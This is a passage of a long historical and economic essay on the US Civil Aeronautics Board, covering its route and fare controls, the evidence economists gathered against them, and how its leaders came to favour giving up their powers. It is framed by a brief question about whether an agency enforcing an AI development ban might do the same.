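# How the leaders of the US Civil Aeronautics Board came to seek its abolition, and whether an agency enforcing an AI ban could do the same

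## What was the Civil Aeronautics Board, and why was it expected to defend itself?

The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) was the United States agency that controlled which airlines could carry passengers between which American cities, and what they could charge, from 1938 until the late 1970s. In the mid-1970s the board's own leaders began to argue that most of this control should end. They relaxed it through their own orders and supported the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which phased out the board's powers and scheduled its closure. The board closed on 1 January 1985.

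An agency can deregulate without being abolished. It can drop most of its rules and still keep its staff, its budget and the option of bringing the rules back, and officials would be far more comfortable stopping there. The CAB's leaders went further and sought abolition. Whether other officials might do the same matters for artificial intelligence too, because some people want governments to prohibit the development of certain AI systems, and a prohibition would need an agency to enforce it. No such agency exists as of December 2026. If one did, it might eventually no longer be needed, and its own staff would probably be among the first to know.

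### What the board controlled

Airlines had wanted a regulator. In the 1920s and early 1930s they depended largely on Post Office contracts to carry mail, and those payments attracted many small operators who struggled to stay solvent. *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2007) describes executives and policymakers of the Depression years as equally eager to replace the "chaos" of the market with government coordination. It cites a 1935 federal report that called it folly to let half a dozen airlines scrape by where there was traffic for one good one.

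The result was the U.S. Congress' *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938), which set up a five-member Civil Aeronautics Authority. A reorganisation in 1940 turned this into the CAB. The president appointed the members for six-year terms with the Senate's consent, could take no more than three from one party, and could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The president also picked the chairman each year, which gave the White House an easy way to change the board's direction without removing anyone.

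An airline needed a certificate from the board to carry passengers between states. Airlines that flew within a single state, such as PSA in California, did not need one. Each certificate covered particular routes, so an airline needed the board's permission to enter the industry and to add routes. It also needed permission to drop a route. Airlines had to file their fares with the board, which could set a minimum, a maximum or the exact price. Mergers needed the board's approval, and it had to refuse any merger that would create a monopoly and so restrain competition or endanger an airline outside the deal. Agreements between airlines also needed approval, and approved agreements were exempt from antitrust law.

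The board subsidized airlines through the rates it set for carrying mail. When it decided what the Post Office would pay an airline, it had to consider how much money the airline needed, beyond its other revenue, to keep developing its service. An airline that could not cover its costs from passengers could therefore receive more per letter than one that could.

The list omits an important power, because the U.S. Congress barred the board from using a certificate to restrict an airline's schedules, equipment or facilities. An airline with permission to fly from Chicago to Denver could do it twice a day or twenty times, in whatever aircraft it liked. Since rivals on a route charged the same fare, they competed by adding departures, and the planes flew with a lot of empty seats. In *Air Transportation Deregulation*, Bailey, an economist who sat on the board in its last years, puts the load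 factor, the share of seats filled, at 50 to 55 per cent through the decade or more before reform.

Congress had moved the CAB's air safety duties to other agencies in 1958 and 1966, so by the 1970s the board handled only economic regulation, deciding which airlines could fly which routes and at what price. Later proposals to close the board would not have ended aircraft inspections.

### Opening a route

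An airline that wanted to fly a new route between two cities had to apply to the board in writing. The board posted notice of the application, and any interested person, including airlines already flying the route, could file a protest before a public hearing. The applicant had to persuade the board that it was "fit, willing, and able" to run the service and that the "public convenience and necessity" required it. The law required the board to refuse the application unless it found that both tests were met.

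The second test was harder to meet. Congress had attached a list of aims to it, including competition "to the extent necessary" for a sound air-transport system, and left the board to decide how much was necessary. For most of its existence, the board decided that very little competition was necessary. According to Borenstein and Rose, a large carrier that wanted to enter a route another airline already served had to show that its entry would not harm the incumbent. This is nearly impossible to show, because a new competitor usually takes its first passengers from other airlines.

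A successful applicant received a certificate that named both end points and every stop between them. The board could add conditions. For example, it might approve a route from one city through a second to a third but forbid nonstop flights between the first and the third. The airline then had to publish its fare, charge exactly that fare with no rebates, and give thirty days' notice of any change. To stop flying a route, even one that lost money, it had to file another application, go through another hearing, and obtain a finding that its departure was in the public interest.

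### The record

Airlines already in business in 1938 did not face any of this. A carrier only had to prove that it had flown continuously since 14 May of that year to receive certificates for the routes it was flying, unless its service had been inadequate. Sixteen airlines got their certificates this way and became the trunk carriers, which held the country's main routes. Mergers had cut them to eleven by the late 1970s.

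From 1938 to 1976 the board did not certify a single new trunk carrier, rejecting scores of applications. Bailey traces the policy to an assumption that airlines resemble railways, where a second company on a route has to lay a second set of tracks. In the early 1970s the board went further and imposed a route moratorium, refusing even to consider applications for new routes.

Passenger traffic grew by 14 to 16 per cent a year between 1938 and 1977. Even the lower rate implies about a 165-fold increase, yet the number of trunk carriers fell by five over the same period. The board slowly let trunk carriers onto one another's routes, which brought some competition. In 1958, one airline had at least 90 per cent of the traffic on twenty-three of the hundred largest city pairs, and two airlines together had at least that share on another fifty-seven. Borenstein and Rose cite these figures from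 the economist Richard Caves.

The board did let in one new class of airline after the Second World War, the local service carriers, which flew subsidised routes to smaller towns and fed passengers to the trunk airlines. It mostly kept them off the trunks' routes until the mid-1960s, when the cost of their subsidies became a political embarrassment. In 1978 they still carried less than a tenth of domestic passenger traffic.

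The board certified no new all-cargo airline between 1956 and 1977. Federal Express existed only because the board had exempted very small aircraft from its rules. The company therefore flew small Falcon jets under a payload limit of 7,500 pounds, when a Boeing 727 could carry 40,000. In 1975 it asked to operate five larger aircraft, and the board refused. Bailey recalls that the company had to send its small planes out wing-tip to wing-tip on its busiest routes.

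The board approved most general fare increases that airlines asked for but distrusted discounts, arguing that they hurt competitors or treated passengers unequally. It had no formal standard for fares until after an investigation that ran from 1970 to 1974. It then adopted a formula that set fares by distance, using average industry costs, a 12 per cent return on investment and a target load factor of 55 per cent, which meant treating a plane just over half full as normal.

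The board's decisions benefited more than just the big airlines. It gave lucrative routes to financially weak carriers and used route awards to reward airlines for serving unprofitable places. Small cities kept flights they would otherwise have lost, and passengers on busy routes unknowingly paid part of the cost. All of these arrangements depended on the board's discretion, and each gave somebody a reason to want the board to continue.

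### The chairmen

Five men held the chair between 1973 and the end. (Richard O'Melia, a sitting member, filled in as acting chairman in early 1975.)

| Chairman | In the chair | President | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Timm | 1973–1974 | Nixon | Businessman and state politician; former head of Washington State's utilities commission |
| John Robson | 1975–1977 | Ford | Lawyer |
| Alfred Kahn | 1977–1978 | Carter | Economist at Cornell; former head of New York's utilities commission |
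| Marvin Cohen | 1978–1981 | Carter | Lawyer |
| Dan McKinnon | 1981–1984 | Reagan | Broadcaster, owner of a San Diego radio station |

Economists led only part of the board's move towards abolition, but it was the best-known part, under Kahn, and people often tell the whole story as their triumph. Kahn had written the standard text on the economics of regulation, and he brought other academics in with him, but he was chairman for little more than a year. Robson, a lawyer, had put the board on record in favour of deregulation in 1976, before Kahn arrived, and another lawyer, Cohen, ran the agency through the first years after the 1978 law. The only other chairman with a degree in economics was Timm, who had a bachelor's from the University of Washington. He defended the old system harder than any of the others, refusing fare cuts that might endanger the airlines' 12 per cent return.

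### Why scholars expected resistance

Until the 1950s, most people who studied regulation believed that markets sometimes fail and that an expert commission repairs the failure, a view later called the public interest theory. By the time Kahn became chairman, few economists still believed it. *Revisionism Revised?* (Levine 1981) describes two decades of research on regulated industries that found inflated prices, blocked innovation and protected incumbents nearly everywhere scholars looked. In a 1976 survey of the field, the economist Roger Noll called public interest theories "no longer widely shared". Levine is a useful guide to the theories that replaced them, but he had served on the CAB's senior staff under Kahn and was summarising these theories in order to argue against them.

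Most of them start from Anthony Downs, whose *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) treated politicians and officials as private individuals pursuing their own ends, much as a firm pursues profit. Politicians want votes. Voters have to spend time and effort to learn how a policy affects them, so they do it only when enough is at stake. Someone who flies once a year and overpays by a few dollars has no reason to follow a fare proceeding, but an airline that stands to gain or lose millions will send lawyers. Policies that take a little from many people and give a lot to a few therefore tend to win, even when the losses are larger than the gains.

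In his 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation", George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and the regulation works mainly for its benefit. Apart from giving it money, he argued, the most valuable thing a government can do for an existing firm is to keep new firms out. One of his examples was that the CAB had not admitted a new trunk carrier since 1938. His theory implies that an agency will take the same position on its own abolition as the industry it regulates. In the 1970s most of the trunk carriers strongly wanted to keep the board, so by this theory the board would defend itself.

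According to a related and older idea, called capture, the industry later wins over an agency that Congress may have created for good reasons. Levine reprints an anonymous regulator's account of how this happens. A man from Indianapolis leaves for Washington after a round of banquets in his honour. Within weeks he discovers that nobody there has heard of him except a group of charming, well-informed people who work for the industry and make him feel appreciated. Timm's golfing holiday in Bermuda with airline executives, at the industry's expense, fits this account. A captured agency defends itself sincerely, because its members have come to see the industry's troubles as the public's.

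Sam Peltzman's "Toward a More General Theory of Regulation" (1976) relaxed Stigler's claim that one group gets all the benefits of regulation. In Peltzman's model, a regulator maximises political support, written M(p, π), which falls as the price p rises, because consumers object, and rises with the industry's profit π, which itself depends on the price. The regulator raises the price until another small increase would lose as much support from consumers as the extra profit would gain from the industry. That point normally lies between the competitive price and the monopoly price, and it moves when demand or technology changes. Such a regulator can therefore act against the airlines, and might well cut fares in a year when travellers were angry. Faced with a proposal for its abolition, it should be expected to offer the public a better deal and keep the power to change that deal later.

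Both of those theories explain an agency's behaviour by the groups outside it. William Niskanen, in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), looked at the person in charge. Salary, reputation, power and patronage all grow with an agency's budget, so the head of a bureau seeks the largest budget the legislature will approve. The head also knows far more than the legislature about what the work costs, and can offer a whole programme at a single total price, which the legislature must accept or reject. In the simplest version of the model, the bureau produces as much as twice the efficient amount. Abolition would cut the budget to zero, the worst outcome for Niskanen's official, so under his theory the official would refuse it outright, whatever the industry thinks.

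Downs reached a similar conclusion in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), but he described more types of official. His officials want power, income, prestige and security, all of which they lose if their agency is abolished. He also described some with mixed motives, including zealots devoted to a particular policy and statesmen loyal to society at large. An agency run by such officials might behave differently. Downs did not expect them to be common at the top of an established bureau, but his is the only one of these theories that allows for them.

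Morris Fiorina and Roger Noll explained the role of Congress. Legislators win votes from both parties by helping constituents who are having trouble with a government agency, including constituents who dislike the agency's programme. A town that wants to keep its flights calls its senator, and the senator calls the board. The senator can help only if the board exists and has enough discretion to grant the favour. Fiorina and Noll concluded that legislators will choose programmes that are more complicated and more discretionary than the task requires. Their account bears more on whether Congress would ever offer to abolish an agency than on how the agency would respond. In what textbooks call the "iron triangle", bureaucrats want to keep their jobs, the favoured groups want their benefits, and legislators want the credit for bringing the two together.

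Except for Downs's, these arguments give almost no weight to the chairman's character. Levine points out that they describe forces that act on an agency whoever runs it, or that select people who are comfortable delivering what those forces require. A professor put in charge should either adapt or leave. The table of chairmen is therefore a sort of test, because on these theories it should hardly matter whether Timm or Kahn was chairman. The predictions about abolition are inferences from theories meant to explain why regulation begins and persists. In the early 1970s, the idea that an agency's leaders might ask for its end was so remote that nobody had much reason to rule it out.

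### How often agencies die

Political scientists held a version of the same belief, that agencies, once created, more or less last for ever. Herbert Kaufman tested it in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). He listed 175 agencies that existed inside the executive departments in 1923 and found that 148 of them still existed in 1973. The other 27, about 15 per cent, had disappeared over those fifty years, while 246 new ones had appeared.

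A quarter of a century later, *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) gave a very different answer. Lewis listed every agency created between 1946 and 1997 that he could find in the federal government's manual, leaving out advisory and multilateral bodies and a few other kinds. Of the 426 agencies on his list, 251 were gone by the end of 1997. Lewis gives this as 62 per cent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent, which is the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article.

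Most of the gap between 15 and 59 per cent comes from which agencies were counted. Kaufman compared the agencies that existed at two dates, so he missed almost all the short-lived ones, such as an agency created in 1930 and closed in 1950. (Lewis describes Kaufman's result as 27 deaths among 421 agencies, which makes death look even rarer, but 246 of those 421 were listed only because they were alive in 1973.) Kaufman's agencies were also all inside cabinet departments, where they may have been better protected than an independent commission like the CAB. Lewis defined death fairly broadly. He counted an agency as terminated if it vanished with all its functions, but also if its name, location and functions had changed, even if much of the staff stayed on. Many of his 251 terminations are reorganisations of that sort.

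Neither Kaufman's figures nor Lewis's include the CAB. It was created after Kaufman's first snapshot and stood outside the departments. It was also created eight years before the period Lewis covers, and he mentions it only as a familiar example of an agency that died. Lewis's results on the causes of termination are more useful here than the overall rate. An agency working under a president of a different party from the one in office at its creation faced a risk of termination about 67 per cent higher in any given year. The risk roughly doubled when one party held both the White House and Congress, and more than tripled when control passed completely from one party to the other. Agencies that Congress had created by statute, as it had the CAB, were about half as likely to die as those a president had set up by order.

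Agencies do sometimes die, then, and the theorists' picture of permanent bureaus needs some correction. But in Lewis's explanation, the losers of the original fight over an agency abolish it once they gain power, and the agency's leaders, if they appear at all, defend it. The CAB fits this badly. Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress when the board began in 1938, and again when they voted to end it in 1978. The board was also well past the most vulnerable age. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the danger peaks about five years after an agency's creation, while politicians are still learning whether it works, and the CAB was thirty-seven when Robson became chairman.

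## What did outside economists find, and how good was their evidence?

Eleven years after the board was created, the economist Keyes (1949) objected in *National Policy Toward Commercial Aviation* to the rules that kept new airlines out of the passenger business. A Hoover Institution history of deregulation treats that article as the start of the case against the board, though it changed nothing at the time.

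One respectable argument for keeping new airlines out was that the industry might be a natural monopoly, where a company's average cost keeps falling as it grows. One large firm can then undercut several small ones until only it remains, so a government might prefer to choose that firm itself and hold down its prices. In *Air Transport and Its Regulators* (1962), the Harvard economist Richard Caves looked for these economies of scale at the level of the whole airline and found no evidence of them. He concluded that the industry could function under "relatively free competition".

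Later cost figures supported the same conclusion. In *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?*, a Caltech lecture printed in 1976, Levine noted that medium-sized airlines such as Continental and Braniff had lower costs than American and TWA. He suggested that an airline beyond some size employs more vice presidents than are worth paying for.

Caves had rebutted an argument for regulation, but he couldn't say what unregulated fares would be. To estimate them, economists had to find airlines that the board did not control.

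### The airlines inside California

The board's authority covered only flights between states, which gave economists a natural experiment, meaning a situation where a law or an accident changes one condition and leaves most others alone. Pacific Southwest Airlines (PSA) flew between Los Angeles and San Francisco in the same types of aircraft as the trunk carriers, and the Federal Aviation Administration certified the planes, pilots and mechanics of both. California's utilities commission could not regulate entry until mid-1965 and did little about fares. The main difference was that PSA did not need the CAB's permission to cut fares.

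In a 1965 *Yale Law Journal* article, Michael Levine compared the fares. The cheapest ticket between Boston and Washington, where only CAB-certificated trunk carriers flew, cost $24.65. The trip between Los Angeles and San Francisco was 59 miles shorter, and PSA charged $11.43 for it in equally modern turboprops and $13.50 by jet. The California route was then the largest air market in the world, and Levine attributed much of its size to the low fares. Bailey adds that people in the industry had thought the route fully developed, but after the intrastate airlines arrived, its traffic grew much faster than traffic on similar regulated routes.

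Two fares on two routes are weak evidence, but William Jordan, an economist at York University in Toronto, assembled a much longer record for a 1970 book, covering all the California carriers from 1949 to 1965. In *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, Jordan (1975) used that record to examine how the intrastate airlines could charge so little and survive. They flew each aircraft for about as many hours a day as the trunk carriers did. But they offered no first class, and they usually installed 5 to 10 per cent more seats, even when he compared all-coach versions of the same aircraft. They also filled more of their seats, with an average load factor over twelve years of 71.2 per cent, against 59.1 per cent in the trunk carriers' coach cabins.

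PSA also produced more seat-miles per employee (a seat-mile is one seat flown one mile), with 1.27 million in 1965 against an average of 603,000 for the trunk carriers. This comparison somewhat overstates PSA's advantage, because the trunks employed staff to handle cargo, which adds no seat-miles. Jordan also compared revenue per employee, a measure biased in the other direction. After allowing for both biases, he still put PSA's output per employee at about double the trunks'.

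The experiment was imperfect. Many airlines entered and left the California market in its first years of open competition, and PSA was one of the survivors. The intrastate airlines also bought many of their early aircraft cheaply, second-hand from the trunk carriers. Jordan counts this as an efficiency, since it kept useful planes flying longer, but the planes were cheap partly because regulated airlines were eager to replace them. An unregulated national industry could not have relied on such bargains. All of these routes were short, so they gave no direct evidence about the price of a flight from New York to Los Angeles.

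### Why high fares did not bring high profits

Under Stigler's theory, an industry protected from new competitors should be very profitable. Jordan estimated that the board let airlines charge 50 to 100 per cent more than they could have without it. Their traffic grew by 12.7 per cent a year from 1946 to 1974. Yet their profits were high only in the mid-1950s and mid-1960s, and several airlines failed or merged.

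George Douglas and James Miller gave the fullest explanation in 1974. Airlines that could not compete on price kept adding departures until the extra cost had consumed the profit. The calculation starts from the break-even load factor, the share of seats an airline must fill to cover the cost of a flight:

break-even load factor = cost of the flight ÷ (fare × number of seats)

A higher fixed fare lets an airline fly emptier planes without losing money. Suppose a flight on a 120-seat plane costs $3,000, including a normal return on the capital tied up in the plane. At a fare of $50, the airline breaks even with 60 passengers, or 50 per cent of the seats filled. At $40, it needs 75 passengers, or 62.5 per cent.

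Airlines flew planes with so many empty seats because travellers tend to look first at the airline with the most departures. An airline with more than half of the flights on a route therefore got an even larger share of the passengers, a pattern researchers called the S-curve. This gave each airline a reason to add flights, even though two airlines could both prosper by running a few full planes.

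Suppose that 600 people a day fly a route at $50 each, and that two airlines, A and B, share it. Suppose also that passengers divide in proportion to the square of each airline's number of flights, an invented rule that produces the S-curve. If one airline has four flights and the other has three, the first gets 16/25 of the passengers, or 64 per cent.

| Daily flights, A and B | Passengers, A and B | Daily profit, A and B |
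|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 300 and 300 | $6,000 and $6,000 |
| 4 and 3 | 384 and 216 | $7,200 and $1,800 |
| 4 and 4 | 300 and 300 | $3,000 and $3,000 |
| 5 and 4 | 366 and 234 | $3,300 and −$300 |
| 5 and 5 | 300 and 300 | $0 and $0 |

Each extra flight raises the profit of the airline that adds it, and the rival then does better to match it than to stay behind. The airlines stop at five flights each because a sixth would lose $300. Each plane then carries 60 people, the break-even number. The airlines still carry the same 600 passengers at the same fare, but the cost per passenger has risen from $30 to $50.

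If the board then set a $60 fare to restore the two airlines' profits, each flight would break even with 50 passengers. Assuming the price deterred nobody, the airlines would increase to six flights each and again make no profit. Borenstein and Rose report that the board repeatedly raised fares to restore profits, after which the airlines added flights and average costs rose. Economists called this the ratchet effect. By the early 1970s the average load factor had dropped below 50 per cent for the first time under the board.

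The theory that airlines competed profits away through extra flights could be tested. The board's fare formula had not kept up with jets, which had cut the cost of long flights more than that of short ones, so fares exceeded costs by more on longer routes. If the theory was right, planes should have been emptier on those routes and on routes with more competitors. Douglas and Miller found both patterns. They also used estimates of what passengers' time was worth to estimate how full planes would be if travellers could trade convenience against price. Actual planes were emptier than that on all routes except fairly short ones with a single airline.

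Airlines also competed on aircraft. The board would not let an airline with older, slower planes charge less than a rival with new ones, so every airline had to buy the new ones. Levine's example is the DC-7, which cost 10 to 20 per cent more to operate than its predecessor and whose only advantage was that it could cross the country without stopping. Brown (1989), in *The Allocation of Aircraft Between Markets Under Regulation and Deregulation*, summarises Douglas and Miller's work as finding that airlines ended up with too many aircraft, and with too many small ones.

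Some of the money probably went to employees. Jordan argued that a union could press for higher pay without fearing that a cheaper new airline would put its members out of work, but he had only fragmentary evidence for this. Later studies of airline wages, which Borenstein and Rose review, mostly suggest that regulation had raised them by a modest 10 to 15 per cent.

This explanation of the missing profits also weakened the industry's case for keeping the board. The airlines could truthfully say they were not getting rich, but that was because they were spending passengers' money on flying empty seats.

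### The comparison of 1975

Senator Edward Kennedy's hearings in 1975 publicised Levine's comparison, updated with fares from 1974. PSA charged $18.75 for the 338 miles between San Francisco and Los Angeles, while the CAB's airlines charged $41.67 for the 399 miles between Boston and Washington.

Both American and PSA flew the Boeing 727-200. American fitted it with 121 seats and filled an average of 55 per cent, carrying about 67 passengers per flight. PSA fitted 158 and filled 60 per cent, carrying about 95. Bailey, who gives these figures, concludes that the price difference reflected fuller planes and denser seating, but the arithmetic supports only part of that conclusion.

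At $41.67 each, American's passengers would have brought in about $2,770 a flight. If that just covered the cost, as the break-even model suggests, spreading the same cost over PSA's 95 passengers would have lowered the fare to about $29.25. That explains $12.40 of the gap, or a little over half. At PSA's price per mile, a 399-mile flight would have cost $22.13, so the extra distance explains another $3.40. About $7.10 of the gap remains unexplained.

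This division is rough. The passenger figures are averages for the aircraft, not counts from these two routes, and carrying more people costs a little more. But PSA's leaner staffing and the trunk airlines' spending on first-class cabins and extra ticket offices could plausibly account for much of the remainder. The figures also show that PSA's advantage on each flight came mostly from its 37 additional seats. Its planes were only slightly fuller than American's, so the familiar complaint about half-empty planes does not explain most of the difference.

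Levine made a similar point about the DC-10. Its designers intended it to carry about 350 passengers, but American airlines typically installed about 250 seats. A DC-10 that counted as half full therefore carried about 125 people, or roughly 36 per cent of the number it was designed for.

California had been able to regulate airline entry since 1965, so by 1974 the figures compared the CAB with a more relaxed regulator rather than with a fully free market. Levine's and Jordan's earlier evidence is less affected by this problem.

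### From two routes to the whole country

In 1972 Theodore Keeler, an economist at Berkeley, estimated what the board cost travellers on routes where no unregulated airline flew. He adjusted the trunk carriers' costs to what he thought they would be under competition. He assumed that planes would have seating as dense as PSA's and be 60 per cent full, and that capital would earn 12 per cent before tax. He calculated the fares that would cover these costs on thirty busy routes, and the published fares were 20 to 95 per cent higher. When he applied his model to the unregulated routes within California, its estimates were within about 3 per cent of the actual fares, which is good evidence that he had not simply assumed the answer.

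Kennedy's subcommittee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to check this work. GAO sent its report, *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, to Congress in 1977. The auditors first reproduced Keeler's results from his data. They had doubts about some of his statistics, so they replaced part of his cost model with the CAB's own and extended the estimate from thirty busy routes to the national system for 1969 to 1974.

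GAO found that actual fares exceeded its estimated competitive fares by 22 to 52 per cent, depending on the year. At the competitive fares, existing passengers would have saved $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year. Airline revenue from those passengers was only $5.4 billion in 1969 and $8.5 billion in 1974. The board's cost model overstated costs on short routes, and GAO thought correcting this might raise the savings to between $1.8 billion and $2.5 billion.

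The auditors also tested how much their estimate depended on their assumptions. When they used the trunk carriers' actual load factors instead of 60 per cent, fares were still 19 to 39 per cent too high. When they used the trunk carriers' actual seating, the excess fell to as little as 6 per cent in one year, though it was 39 per cent in another. So the estimate depended heavily on assuming that passengers would accept tighter seating for a lower fare.

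Passengers in California and Texas had accepted less legroom. Levine offered odder evidence from the Atlantic routes, where travellers joined bird-watching societies and Scottish-American friendship clubs to qualify for cheap group flights. They were also willing to leave from Long Beach instead of Los Angeles and land in Glasgow instead of London. Travellers willing to do this for a lower fare would probably accept less legroom too.

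One of GAO's results favours the board. The excess fell from 52 per cent in 1969 to 22 per cent in 1974. The board was applying stricter standards when it set fares during those years, and GAO credited it with trying to reduce the waste. A defender of the board could have argued that it was learning, but even in 1974 GAO estimated the overcharge at $1.5 billion.

### The industry's replies

The airlines and their allies had several answers. One was that Boston has worse weather than San Francisco, which might raise costs, but Federal Aviation Administration data showed no additional cost. Another was that the California route might be cheaper because it was busier, but the two routes carried similar traffic, about 915,000 passengers in the west and 981,000 in the east. Jordan had already dealt with the same objection by comparing the trunk and intrastate carriers on the same California routes.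 The intrastate airlines had fuller planes there because they matched their schedules more closely to when people wanted to travel.

The best answer to all such objections was to compare two fares on the same route, because neither weather nor distance could explain the difference. In January 1976, according to Levine, a passenger could fly from Los Angeles to San Francisco for $22.50, but the CAB's fare for the same flight, charged on tickets bought outside California, was $44. Between Dallas and San Antonio, the CAB's fare was $37, while Southwest, flying the same route within Texas, charged $25 during business hours and $15 at night and on weekends.

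The hearings also gave the industry a chance to explain the gap. The Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade group, studied the causes and could account for only about $6 of a difference that was $20 to $30 on most routes. This is unusually strong evidence because the association had an interest in explaining as much of the difference as it could.

The argument about small towns was harder to settle. The airlines said that profits from busy or long routes paid for service to places that could not support it, as the board intended. Levine doubted that the profits were used this way. American claimed to be losing money on all its routes between Boston, New York and Washington, but it kept flying them many times a day and never asked the board for permission to drop them. He concluded that American found those routes worth having. If, as in the load-factor model, airlines spent the surplus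 from a busy route on more flights along it, little was left for small towns. For towns that did need help, Levine proposed that the government pay an airline to fly two round trips a day.

The economists had shown that restricting the whole industry was an expensive way to protect small towns' flights. Their work did not prove that every small town would keep its flights without those restrictions, or establish how many towns needed protection.

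Albert Casey, the president of American Airlines, raised a different worry in a debate printed in the AEI Journal on Government and Society (1977). He said airlines had to commit enormous sums to aircraft years in advance and needed "order and stability" to do it. The experience of PSA, an intrastate airline, gives some reason to doubt this, since it began flying turboprop Electras less than eleven months after the first trunk carrier did, without protection from the CAB. But PSA was small and bought only a few planes at a time, so Casey's objection was not fully tested before 1978.

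The California routes were also short, so they could not show whether fares could be much lower on long flights. The nearest thing to evidence was a 1966 application by World Airways, a charter company, to fly across the country for $79. Levine, then a lawyer at the board, worked with an airline economist and calculated that World would earn 30 to 40 per cent on its investment with two-thirds to three-quarters of its seats full. The board never tested the figure. It gave the application low priority, then dismissed it under its own rule because three years had passed without a hearing. A decade later the regular cross-country fare was $174.

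### What the studies failed to foresee

The economists were much better at describing what the board had done than at predicting what would happen without it. GAO warned at the time that its own study left open several questions about what would happen if regulation changed or ended. Many advocates of deregulation were less careful. Kleit writes in *Competition without Apology*, a broadly favourable account from 1991, that they had wrongly expected a great many new carriers.

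Levine's 1976 lecture shows how the mistake came about. He expected more airlines, each smaller and serving fewer routes, because the studies had found no advantage in size. Those studies had measured the cost of flying planes on the networks that the board had approved, which mostly ran directly from one city to another. After 1978 the airlines rebuilt their networks around hubs, where passengers from many cities change planes at a central airport. An airline can sell tickets between 55 pairs of cities if its hub is connected to ten others, and between 210 pairs if it is connected to twenty. Size became an advantage because each added city created many new pairs. The old data could hardly have revealed this, since the board's route awards had prevented airlines from building hubs. The California experiment didn't reveal it either, because PSA served no more than five airports at a time before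 1965.

A former deregulator, who later ran a small airline that failed, wrote about the error in The American Prospect. World Airways could fly a DC-10 between Newark and Los Angeles for up to 20 per cent less than American or United, but still went out of business. The reformers had also expected any airline that charged too much to attract a competitor, because a plane can move to a new route overnight. But the competitor also needed a gate and permission to land, and the established airlines held both at the best airports.

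The economists were wrong about fares as well. Levine predicted a simpler fare structure, with differences mainly between busy and quiet hours and between luxury and basic service. Instead, airlines learned to charge very different prices for seats on the same flight. They used rules such as a compulsory Saturday-night stay to separate business travellers from holidaymakers, and they used computers to adjust the number of cheap seats as a flight filled up. PSA had kept its fares simple, so nothing in the California evidence suggested this either.

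Levine had expected passengers to accept less frequent flights in exchange for lower fares, but because of hubs they gave up less frequency than he had feared. Bailey (1992), in *Airline Deregulation*, judged that travellers had gained more from the frequency of flights than from lower fares.

These errors weaken the main finding much less, because the estimates of the overcharge did not depend on how many airlines would survive, and the two prices on one route were a plain fact. The errors do weaken any claim that economists knew what they were recommending. Economists had good evidence that the board's control of fares and entry was costly, and fairly good evidence that travellers would prefer cheaper flights on more crowded planes. But they mostly extrapolated their predictions about the industry that would replace the old one from a few small airlines in two states.

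Levine made another bad prediction in 1976, when he described what deregulation would bring but told his audience that it was unlikely to happen. He argued that the airlines and aircraft manufacturers had too much to lose, that congressmen liked providing flights for small towns, and that "the regulators like their jobs". He expected the board to become a little tougher about fare increases and a little more lenient about new routes, but that same year, under Robson, it came out in favour of deregulation.

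## How did the board's leaders come to favour giving up its powers?

Levine had good reason to think that regulators would not give up their jobs. An official loses little when the agency loosens its rules, more when a law removes its power to make them, and most when the agency is abolished. Over about three years, the CAB's leaders moved from supporting looser rules to supporting such a law and then abolition, though some never went as far as supporting abolition. Accounts of the CAB often fail to distinguish these positions, which makes it sound as though its leaders had wanted to close it all along.

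| Date | Who | Looser rules | A law cutting the board's powers | Abolishing the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1975 | Roy Pulsifer's staff group | Yes | Yes, ending control of entry, exit and fares | Not proposed |
| April 1976 | John Robson, chairman | Yes | Yes, but gradually | Not proposed |
| Mid-1977 | Alfred Kahn, new chairman | Yes | Undecided how far to go | Not proposed |
| August 1978 | Alfred Kahn | Yes | Yes | Yes |
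| August 1978 | Gloria Schaffer, nominee to the board | Yes | Yes, but gradually | Would not predict it |
| September 1978 | Marvin Cohen, nominee to the board | Yes | Yes | Yes, if deregulation worked |

Kahn's position in 1977 is known mainly from what he wrote and said decades later.

### Doubts among the staff

J. Michael Roach was a lawyer on the board's staff from 1967 to 1974. One of his assignments was to write the board's explanation of why it had given a route to a particular airline. He received only the airline's name, so he made up the reasons, and the board did not change a word. The experience turned him against regulation, and he compared it to Paul's conversion on the road to Damascus. The Hoover Institution history takes this story from Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk's book *The Politics of Deregulation*.

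In a route case, the evidence from the hearing was supposed to decide the winner, and the board's written opinion was supposed to explain how. If a staff lawyer could supply the reasoning after the board had chosen a winner, the evidence had probably not decided much. The members corrected nothing in Roach's draft, as they surely would have if they'd had good reasons that they hadn't passed on to him. More likely, the board was sharing out routes and it was this airline's turn.

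Roach left in 1974. The theories of regulation would predict roughly this, since an official who stops believing in an agency's work is likely to leave, and those who still believe in it remain in charge. Roy Pulsifer stayed, although he had also stopped believing in the board's work.

The economists' work on airlines had convinced Pulsifer, the assistant director of the Bureau of Operating Rights. In 1975 the board asked him to study its own regulation. He chose three colleagues from the staff and one outsider, Lucile Keyes, the economist who had objected to the entry rules in 1949. In their July report, the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Regulatory reform, report of C.A.B. special staff* (1975), they recommended changing the law to eliminate restrictions on entry, exit and fares over three to five years.

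With Keyes in the group, this conclusion was fairly predictable, so the report is weak as independent evidence about airlines, though it is better evidence about how officials behave. Niskanen expected a bureau to use its inside knowledge to get more money from the legislature, but Pulsifer's group used its knowledge to argue that the main part of the job was not worth doing. If Congress had followed the group's advice, a bureau concerned with operating rights would have had few rights left to grant.

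The report carried the special staff's name, and the board's five members were free to ignore it. The economist Robert Litan, quoted in the Hoover history, said that the airlines and the board were the only witnesses who defended the existing system at Senator Kennedy's hearings earlier that year.

### Robson asks for a weaker board

When John Robson became chairman in 1975, he "didn't have very many views" on airline regulation, he said later. He had discussed several posts with the Ford administration and expected that no agency would have money for new programmes. He chose the board because airline deregulation was already under discussion, and he thought people seldom get the chance to change anything significant.

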